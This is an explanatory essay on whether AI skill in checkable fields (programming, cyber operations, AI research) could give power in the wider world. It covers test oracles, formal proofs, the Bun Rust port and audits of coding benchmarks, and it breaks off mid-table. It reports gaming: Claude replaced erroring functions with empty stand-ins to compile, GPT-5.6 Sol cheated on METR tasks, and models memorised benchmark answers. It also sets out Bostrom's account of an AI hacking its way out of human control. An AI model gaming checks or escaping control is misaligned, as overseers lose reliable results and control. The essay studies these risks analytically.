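# Software, Cyber Operations and AI Research: Whether Skill in Checkable Domains Gives Power Outside Them

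## The closed-domain argument and the reply from software

A verifiable domain is a field of work where a computer can score an answer quickly, with little computation and without a person's judgment, and where the score stays close to what people want from the work. Chess is one, since the rules determine who won. Much of mathematics and programming comes close, because a proof checker can confirm a proof and a test suite can compare a program's output with expected results. AI systems have tended to overtake people in such fields first, in large part because of the scoring procedure, called a *verifier*.

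People disagree about what this order of arrival implies for power. Some find it reassuring, because a system can play Go better than any person and still change little about how people live. Others reply that programming is also a checkable field, and that programs run banks, power grids and the development of AI itself. The answer depends on how much software work a machine can check, and on what might keep skill in that work from giving lasting control over anything outside a computer.

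### Training against a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes how developers apply it to language models. They give the model a problem, and the model writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. If the answer is correct, the training procedure adjusts the model to make similar chains more likely, and if it is wrong, to make them less likely. This is repeated over very many problems. Formally, training raises the average of r(x, y), where x is a problem, y is the model's answer and r is the score. The only feedback the model gets from this process is r, so if the score is carelessly designed, the model still learns to satisfy it.

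In earlier stages of training, the model learns to imitate text, mostly written by people, by predicting the next word. This pulls it towards human performance. Training on a score does not impose the same limit. Toner's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and kept improving after it passed the best human players, because the rules still determined which side had won.

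The cost of scoring determines how far this can go. If people must grade each attempt, the developer can use only as many attempts as it can pay people to grade, and hard problems need expert graders. With an automatic verifier, computing power becomes the main limit. After training, a system can also use the verifier to try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes. A system with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95^64), if the attempts fail independently.

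Games came first because they include their own scoring. In the 2010s reinforcement learning took AI to human level and beyond in Atari games, Go and Dota 2. Mathematics and code followed once developers could make the method work on language models; OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning model", o1, in September 2024. Toner warns against describing these fields as the ones with right answers. There is a right answer to whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical, but someone has to run an experiment to find it. A request for a poem that satisfies fixed constraints has no single right answer, but a program can check many such constraints at once.

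### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized from this history. He argued that the easier it is to check a task reliably, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His argument starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, while others are much harder to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check, whereas anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it helps a population takes years. People can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, as when a teacher writes an answer key or an engineer writes test cases.

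Wei gives five conditions that make a task verifiable in his sense. A game of chess, an ordinary coding task and a business strategy differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

| Wei's condition | A game of chess | Fixing a billing error in a program that has tests | A company's plan to enter a new country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | The rules fix win, draw and loss | Engineers agree on whether the tests pass, less often on whether the tests capture the billing rules | Directors may want profit, market share or mere survival |
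| Fast: checking takes seconds | Two programs can finish a game in seconds | Seconds or minutes for many test suites | Years |
| Scalable: many checks run at once | Thousands of games in parallel | Thousands of copies in parallel | One company, one attempt |
| Low noise: the score follows the quality of the solution | The result is what the players want | Depends on how much of the program's behaviour the tests cover | Rivals, exchange rates and luck all move the result |
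| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Three outcomes per game, but averages over many games rank players finely | Share of tests passed, or running time | Profit ranks outcomes, but only for the plan that the company tried |

The results of a business strategy can be measured, but the company gets only one measurement, years later, and cannot tell how much of the result the strategy caused. Feedback on the coding task is much closer to feedback in chess, but it is noisy because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

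Wei's main illustration is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons is the kind of problem it handles, and it meets all five conditions. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets them. He also predicts a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI far better at verifiable tasks than at others.

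"Law" is a strong word for a generalisation from about a decade of results, and the evidence for it is less independent than it looks. Wei points out that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, that nearly all the popular ones were easy to verify, and that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have trouble becoming popular. So researchers have measured progress mostly where it was easy to measure, and they know much less about how fast AI improves elsewhere. The research institute Epoch AI said in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) that AI has largely exhausted the short, text-only, easily graded tests, and that work that is hard to grade is one of the places where meaningful tests remain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned that its November 2026 estimate of how fast Anthropic's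 models are improving is based on an index that covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real gain.

### Skill, access, effect and power

A domain can be verifiable without being closed. It is verifiable to the extent that results can be scored easily and accurately. A *closed domain* is one whose rules and outcomes stay inside a simulation or formal system, so success there changes little elsewhere. Chess is both verifiable and closed. A payroll program is largely verifiable, but it moves real money, so work on it affects the *open world*, meaning the people, institutions and physical equipment outside any such system, where feedback is slow and noisy.

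An intruder targeting a town's water utility would have to take several separate steps to get from skill to power. Finding a flaw in a copy of the pump-control program on the intruder's own laptop takes skill but doesn't affect the utility. The intruder has *access* once they can run commands or read data on the utility's own server, with or without permission. An *effect* is a change in the world that access brings about, such as the pumps stopping. An intruder who reads the server's files for a month and then leaves has had access but hasn't stopped the pumps.

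*Leverage* is how large an effect a given amount of work on software can have outside the computer. A month of work on a program that a thousand utilities use might stop the pumps in many towns, while the same work on a program that one utility wrote for itself might stop them in only one. *Power* is a lasting ability to change what other people and institutions can do, even when they resist. An intruder who stops a utility's pumps has an effect but no power if the engineers run the pumps by hand, wipe the server and close the flaw. A software supplier has some power if the utility cannot replace it and it raises its fees each year over the utility's protests.

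### The argument that superhuman AI comes first where it matters least

The closed-domain argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI reaches superhuman skill first in domains where checking an answer is cheap.
2. Such domains are bounded, so winning in them changes little elsewhere.
3. The domains that confer power, such as politics, business and war, give slow and noisy feedback.

Therefore superhuman AI comes first where it matters least.

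This argument and the reply below are reconstructions, assembled from writers who would not all accept the whole. Wei holds the first premise but shows no sign of holding the second, since he credits AlphaEvolve with operational as well as mathematical improvements. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to defending the other two premises, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not claiming that AI will matter little. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split "intelligence" into capability and power, and they expect control to stay primarily with people and organisations even when AI is very advanced.

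Their reason is how technologies spread. The law review site Jotwell summarises it with an example from legal work. Building a better language model is invention, turning the model into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, which happens through broader social processes. A model's benchmark score belongs to the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust intuitions drawn from games. Velikov, summarising *AI as Normal Technology*, writes that an advantage in speed rarely matters outside such constrained settings.

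The argument concludes that AI will become good at some domains before others, but its premises don't determine how long that gap will last. Toner raises two questions that bear on its length. She asks where else, beyond mathematics and code, developers can grade answers automatically, and how far training in the graded areas improves performance in the others. If automatic grading extends to many more areas, or if training in the graded areas helps enough elsewhere, AI would become good at the slow, noisy domains as well. That would weaken the argument without any appeal to software's place in the world.

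On the first question, developers can have one language model grade another's work. This works for almost any task, but nothing guarantees that the grades reflect what people care about. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecasts in a passage Toner quotes that models will become good enough judges of "more subjective things" for training to extend to many tasks. On the second question, Toner reports some spillover. Models trained heavily on mathematics and code seem to have learned to notice an error, go back and try again, which helps with nearly any problem. She adds that researchers have no principled way to predict how far such gains will extend. She guesses that automatic grading will reach only a small share of what people want from AI, but that the spillover will be large enough for small, hand-made training sets to cover much of the rest. If she is right,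 the first premise holds, but it is reassuring only for a short time.

### The reply from software

The reply leaves the first premise alone and attacks the second, with a single family of counterexamples.

- R1. Code, cyber operations and AI research are checkable enough to train on.
- R2. Software controls much of the world.
- R3. Skill in software converts into control over what software runs.

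Therefore at least one of the domains where superhuman AI comes early is a domain that confers power.

R1 requires less than full verification, since a score that is often right can be enough to train on even if it is too unreliable to trust with a bank's ledger. R2 is hard to deny as a statement about equipment and institutions. The reply depends mostly on R3, which does not follow from the other two. Software runs the utility's pumps, but the utility, not a brilliant programmer on its staff, decides which software to install, who holds the passwords and when to switch the system off.

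The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave R3 its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* lists the six "superpowers" that he thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. Two of them, hacking and technology research, are central to this dispute. An AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control, and it could use technology research to create military force or surveillance. The other four are intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation and economic productivity. Strategizing and social manipulation lack a quick, easy way to check results, so an AI that was superhuman only at software would start without those two superpowers.

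*Superintelligence 8* answers that a system can use one skill to make up for the lack of another. Strong skill in AI research might let it build the social skills it lacks, and hacking could bring in funds which, with merely human powers of persuasion, might win the help of human researchers. The guide does not estimate how likely these routes are to work. Bostrom's superpowers are also relative to other nearby agents, so an AI that finds flaws faster than any person has no hacking superpower if the people defending the systems use an equally good AI.

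*AI 2027* comes closest of these works to asserting the whole reply. In it, a fictional company automates coding and uses the result to speed up AI research, and the resulting systems eventually gain great influence over government and industry. AI's speeding up of AI research would matter even if hacking gave no wider power.

A defender of the closed-domain argument can give up the claim that software as a whole is closed and argue that only some tasks within it are. Writing a function that passes its tests is a bounded task with a quick score. Choosing what to build, getting permission to install it and keeping control after the owner objects have the slow and noisy feedback described in the third premise. This position is better than the original one, and it leaves the empirical question of how far quick, easy checking extends along the path from skill to power.

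### How well AI systems program in late 2026

The systems are already strong on the first step of that path, but still uneven. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models from 1 to 10 October 2026 on 100 change requests that practising engineers had written for large codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but only 26.6% and 23.4% of their runs earned full credit. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which the company says coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. It is also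 the first model OpenAI has deployed externally with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

The companies' accounts are claims about their own products. The benchmark is biased in the other direction because Vrdoljak and colleagues picked tasks that current models found difficult, so its figure of a quarter is not an estimate of how often these systems finish ordinary work. A second test found nearly the same gap, though it too concentrated on hard cases. Researchers led by Alibaba collected requests on which real users had struggled with coding agents. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 69.9% of the acceptance criteria on average and completed 26.4% of the 273 tasks in full, according to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026).

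A developer training a model can use partial credit, such as a score of 70%, because it shows which attempts came closer, and that is all R1 needs. A company that wants to install the change needs full credit. Otherwise it has to find and repair the missing 30% first, and the score doesn't show where the problems are.

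## What tests, execution and proofs establish about a program

A program can pass every case in a coding test and still be wrong, because the cases can cover only some inputs and their expected outputs are sometimes incorrect.

### Tests and the oracle problem

A *test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right one. The *test oracle* is whatever determines the right result. For example, a programmer testing a function that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers can work out that 4 and 10 should give 7 and write the 7 into the test. A machine can then repeat the check with very little computation.

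For many programs, nobody can easily supply the right answer to check the output against. This is called the *oracle problem*. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker observed in 1982 that people often write a program because they don't know the answer, as with a weather model. Engineers can only partly get around the problem. They can compare the program's output with that of another program that does the same job, such as an earlier version. They can check a property that any right answer must have, for example that a sorting program returns the items it was given, in order. Or they can run the program and watch for crashes, which requires no knowledge of its purpose but misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

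An automated oracle is itself a program and can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests eight checks meant to expose defects in code that grades AI agents. Defects were planted in the code one at a time, and the checks caught 54 of the 57 that demonstrably changed its behaviour. In July 2024, an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers after passing the firm's own automated check, which contained a bug.

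An oracle can correctly apply a rule that is itself wrong. A *specification* is a statement of what a program should do. *Verification* checks whether the program meets the specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification is what people need. Suppose a billing program's specification calls for a late fee after 30 days. The program charges the fee on day 31, so it passes verification. If the company's contracts promised customers 30 working days, the bills are wrong, and someone has to read the contracts to find the error because no test based on the specification will reveal it.

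### Why passing tests is evidence and not proof

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming theory, told a NATO conference in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. If the midpoint function takes two 32-bit numbers, it has 2^64 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, a computer would need about 585 years to try them all (2^64 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds). A function of one 32-bit number has only 2^32 possible inputs, which the same computer could test in about four seconds. Those tests would amount to a proof if the oracle was right. Most real programs have far more possible inputs than either function, because their input includes files, network traffic and the timing of events.

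The obvious way to write the midpoint function is to add the two numbers and halve the sum, but a sum too large for a signed 32-bit integer wraps round to a negative number. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that the search routine he wrote for Java's standard library had contained this mistake for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The routine fails only on lists of about a billion items or more, which programmers had rarely searched.

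Testing can still give a numerical estimate of a program's reliability if the trials resemble its actual use. If the program fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and it falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that the program fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

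Under the rule, very demanding claims require an impossible amount of testing. Civil aviation uses a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show this at the same confidence, a program must run for 3 billion hours without failing, which is about 340,000 years. A thousand copies in parallel would need 340 years, and if the developer changes the program, the testing has to start again. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published this kind of argument in 1993, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in Britain. Littlewood and Strigini added that, for someone with no strong prior reason to trust a program, a period without failure gives only about an even chance of another of the same length.

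### Which qualities a machine can check

People want more from software than right answers, and some of the other qualities are much harder to check automatically.

| Quality | What a machine can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Output on given inputs | Whether the output matches the oracle's | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Speed | Running time on a fixed workload | Whether the workload resembles real use |
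| Memory safety (using only memory that the program properly holds) | Some compilers reject whole classes of error, and other tools catch errors as the program runs | Code that opts out of the compiler's checks |
| Security | Whether a particular attack works | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Maintainability (how easily people can change the program later) | Rough signs, such as duplicated code | The cost of changes over the following years |
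| Fitness for users | Usage and complaints, after release | Whether the program meets the need that people had |

Security is hard to check because it is a claim about all inputs. A program that mishandles one input in 2^64 would meet almost any reliability target, since ordinary users would practically never send that input, but an attacker searches for it and sends it. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker's inputs don't resemble the trials.

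Confirming that a program has a flaw is much easier than confirming that it has none. Someone who claims to have found a flaw can supply an input that triggers it, and a machine can check the claim by running the program. Only a proof would offer comparable evidence that the program has no flaws.

### What a proof adds

A *formal proof* about a program is a chain of logical steps from a precise description of the program to the conclusion that it meets its specification. A proof checker, usually a fairly small program, confirms each step. For the midpoint function, a single proof can cover every pair of numbers.

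The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can access. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Testing had found 16 defects, and the proof work uncovered another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and was about 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of the kernel.

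CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found errors in every one. Those in CompCert were all in parts that the proof didn't cover, although the researchers had spent about six years of processor time on the search.

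Both proofs rest on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly. Its model of the processor also left out timing, which attackers can use to infer secret data, as the Spectre attacks of 2018 did on many processors. Jon Bentley had also missed Bloch's bug when he proved a version of the same search method correct in a well-known book, because his proof treated numbers as if they had no largest value.

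*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines the risk that compilers pose to zkVMs, systems that produce cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a program correctly. If a compiler mistranslates the program, the evidence is valid only for the mistranslated version. The researchers take known errors in LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, and have an AI agent search for a valid program in the language Rust that gives a wrong result because of the error. They keep only the errors for which the agent finds such a program. Dijkstra's point applies to this search too, and the researchers warn the agent that a failed search doesn't prove that no such program exists.

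### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Proof-writing suits AI because a proof checker accepts only valid steps, whoever wrote them. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues in September 2025, tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools automate much of the proving, on 44% in Verus, which works with Rust, and on 27% in Lean. On a different Dafny test, which supplied the program and required only the proof work, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

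*Heimdall* (2026) applies the same idea to existing software. It translates eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust. A language model writes the translation and tries again whenever a check fails, using feedback that may include compiler errors, diagnostics from the kernel's safety checker, breaches of a safety policy, or a counter-example from Z3, a solver that can search for cases where the two versions behave differently. In the main design, a separate controller, not the model, decides when a translation moves to the next check.

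These projects suggest that AI now does much of the proof work for small programs. They don't show how much work a proof on the scale of seL4 would take today. They also still need a specification, which the benchmark supplied in advance and *Heimdall* takes from the old program. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that as proofs became easy to produce, the hard part would be writing the specification.

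### The Bun port

A port, which translates a working program into another language, is close to the best case for automatic checking because the new version should do what the old one did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a port of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month. Between 3 and 14 May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

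Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which became the next list of jobs. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. These compiled, but Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

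The next step was to run Bun's test suite. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against either version. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 individual checks. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main codebase once the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

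Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it) and says his team has fixed them all. One came from a line of code that both added a file to a list and checked the result. In Zig the line always ran, but Rust drops that kind of check from release builds, so the ported program added the file only in debug builds. Another came from a placeholder number that cut how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

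Developers choose tests to cover particular features and past bugs, not as a random sample of what users do. The 3/n rule therefore doesn't apply, so 1,386,826 clean checks don't establish the bound it would give, a failure rate below about one in 460,000.

The old version was also an imperfect standard to test against. The port copied at least one error from the Zig code, and Sumner says version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. One test passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a file with 25,000 nested tables, which was too deep for the old version. The Rust version failed this test because it used less memory and read the file successfully.

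Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics say the developers altered some tests so that the Rust port would pass. Sumner says that they skipped or deleted no tests, which doesn't rule out edits. The nested-table test shows that an edit can be legitimate, but a person has to judge which edits are.

Memory safety was the main reason for the move. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors before the program runs, which amounts to a limited proof that covers every input. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to ensure some of that safety. Within days of the merge, a developer reported that a function outside those blocks could leave the program with a pointer to memory it no longer held, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a second-hand summary of the report.

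After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began *fuzzing* Bun's parsers, feeding them huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see what breaks. By July, about 100 billion runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes. The software company Prisma ran the port in production and found that it behaved better than the stable release under the conditions the company cared about. But Prisma warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing and the translated code needed review.

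The first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). It also contained many new features, so checking the port explains only part of the delay. Shortly before the release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* of missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting a decision.

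Most projects would find this hard to copy. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says it takes, among other things, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite. The test suite can come from another project. Bun's October release includes a TypeScript type checker ported from an existing one, and Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports that the checker passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. But results depend on which tests are used. Bun aims to be a drop-in replacement for Node.js, an older and more widely used program. On Node's own tests, Bun 1.4 passes 403 of 415 for one web-server component but only 22 of 110 for a debugging component.

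### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, gives an AI less help than Sumner's agents had. The AI must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, using the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run. It can run the original whenever it is unsure of the right output, so there is almost no oracle problem. The graders hold back other tests, so a program that only stores the answers to the examples will fail.

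Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI guesses that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rarely used command for changing date annotations. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark's early results with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The original programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the results, because AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others it seemed to have memorized.

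Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said on Epoch AI's podcast that precise specification helps a model keep going on such long tasks, because the model can determine how much of the job remains. He describes the benchmark as helping to answer whether AI can do anything in software engineering if people tell it very precisely what to do. People who commission a new program usually can't give such precise instructions. A company that wants a new billing system has to work out with its accountants, lawyers and customers what a correct bill is, and may have no finished system to consult.

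## How often AI-written code that passes its tests is still wrong

Audits of AI-written code that had passed its tests have found that 8% to 32% of it was wrong. The figures differ partly because auditors varied in how thoroughly they checked and how they defined "wrong". Tests also reject correct code, pass code that a project's maintainers would not accept, and sometimes give a full score to a system that has not done the task.

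Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI reads the report and the code as it stood at the time, then writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that other functions still work. The projects' developers have already fixed each problem, so auditors can also compare the AI's patch with the official fix.

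### Wrong code that passes

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers decide whether a patch is correct. One of them, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches from three AI systems, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed when run against every test that the projects' developers had written. PatchDiff also generated tests to look for inputs on which a patch and the official fix behaved differently. These tests flagged 260 patches (30%), including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught.

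A patch can differ from the official fix without being wrong, because the fix may include behaviour that nobody asked for. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain, so between 29% and 95% of that sample were wrong. More testing would not narrow the range much, because the problem report often doesn't specify what the program should do with the input in question (the oracle problem again).

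Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, ran a stricter audit on a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, a language model then tried to write a new test that the official fix would pass and the patch would fail. Patches for 58.2% of the tasks passed the hidden tests and survived this audit. The audit therefore overturned about 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. The paper reports the loss as 26.8% of passing patches, but that is the share of all 500 tasks. Some of the 134 may be acceptable alternatives, like the four in PatchDiff's sample, because the audit counts a difference from the official fix as evidence of an error.

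Ma and colleagues also tested whether a better specification would help. In one task, users complained that the axis of a certain kind of histogram did not adjust to fit the data. The formal specification for this task requires the program to return a box that contains every point, with each side touching at least one of them. Given formal specifications like this, the model passed the hidden tests on about 95% of tasks, and the rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points when a machine-checked proof was also required. Given specifications in structured prose, it passed on 97.8% of tasks, but the rate fell by 17.8 points under the audit.

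The two results are not quite comparable, because the audit of the prose condition checked for any difference from the official fix. A patch that differed in a way the specification allows would pass the proof but fail the audit. However, the proof also rules out violations of the specification on inputs the audit didn't test.

The researchers wrote these specifications with the help of AI agents that could see the official fix, which nobody has for a new problem. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification first, it solved no more tasks than it did without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed were usually right about the functions they covered but left out others that the fix also had to change.

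### Right code that fails

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly in the tests:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of the official fix. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A correct solution that used any other name would fail.
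- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One official change had fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Epoch AI had been confident that the rate was between 5% and 10%.

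OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34% of the public tasks.

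The best models had by then passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, leaving about 144 failures. Even if every failure was on a broken task, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks. Some of these are easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A benchmark's errors can therefore raise or lower a score, and nobody can correct the score without checking each task.

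Strengthening the tests can also make them reject correct patches. The SWE-ABS team generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, using the official fixes as a guide. Wu and colleagues report that the team then inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests were tied to particular behaviour of the official fix. The team revised or removed those tests. The improved suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or 19.8%.

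Some correct code fails for reasons unrelated to what the tests demand. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, measured this without judging any code, using cases where a language model had reproduced a developer's fix word for word. Such copies should pass, but on a set of Java bugs, the archived results listed 33.5% of GPT-4's exact copies as failures, compared with 2.5% for another model, RepairLLaMA. These failures come from the system that runs the tests, and they could unfairly make one model look worse than another. UTBoost, another study in Wu and colleagues' review, repaired the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and that repair alone changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

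### Code that works but that a project would reject

An open-source project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes it accepts, want more than working code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other proposal, without knowing which patches came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 official fixes that their projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

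Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other rejected patches broke something else or did not fix the problem, and the tests had missed these errors.

The result describes AI coding as of 2025, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human contributors can usually respond to criticism, but each model had only one attempt. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults.

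In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects. METR staff read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The staff guessed that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the projects' own developers had spent on each task on average.

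Outside such experiments, rejection is a poor measure of quality, because maintainers often know or suspect that an AI wrote the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for closing pull requests they considered AI slop. Some named a failed build or an incorrect fix. Others objected to AI-written code on principle, or wrote only that it looked AI-generated. In most cases they gave no reason.

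### Scores earned without doing the task

A system that cannot solve a task, or can solve it only with difficulty, may still find a way to make the grader report success. This problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe an early setup for automatically repairing the PHP programming language in which the patched version of PHP helped grade its own tests.

METR (2026) reported in June that it could not reliably measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating, which it detected more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The tasks are mostly programming problems that take people from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an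 attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours under that rule, but over 270 hours if the same attempts were counted as successes.

Leaving those attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, on which the estimate depends most. R&D World reports that the resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. METR's account also had to pass a review by OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publication.

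A model can also score well by remembering the answer, which breaks no rule but defeats the purpose of the test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the setting's name from a later version of the software. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks.

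### AI reviewers and generated tests

If tests miss errors, developers can add a second AI that reads each patch, runs it and decides whether to accept it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this in November 2026 with three current Claude models. They took 90 patches to Django, a toolkit for building websites, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using the SWE-ABS tests and a check of every label. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The models could run code and write their own tests, but they could not access the internet or see the official fix.

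| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) | Mean cost of a review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
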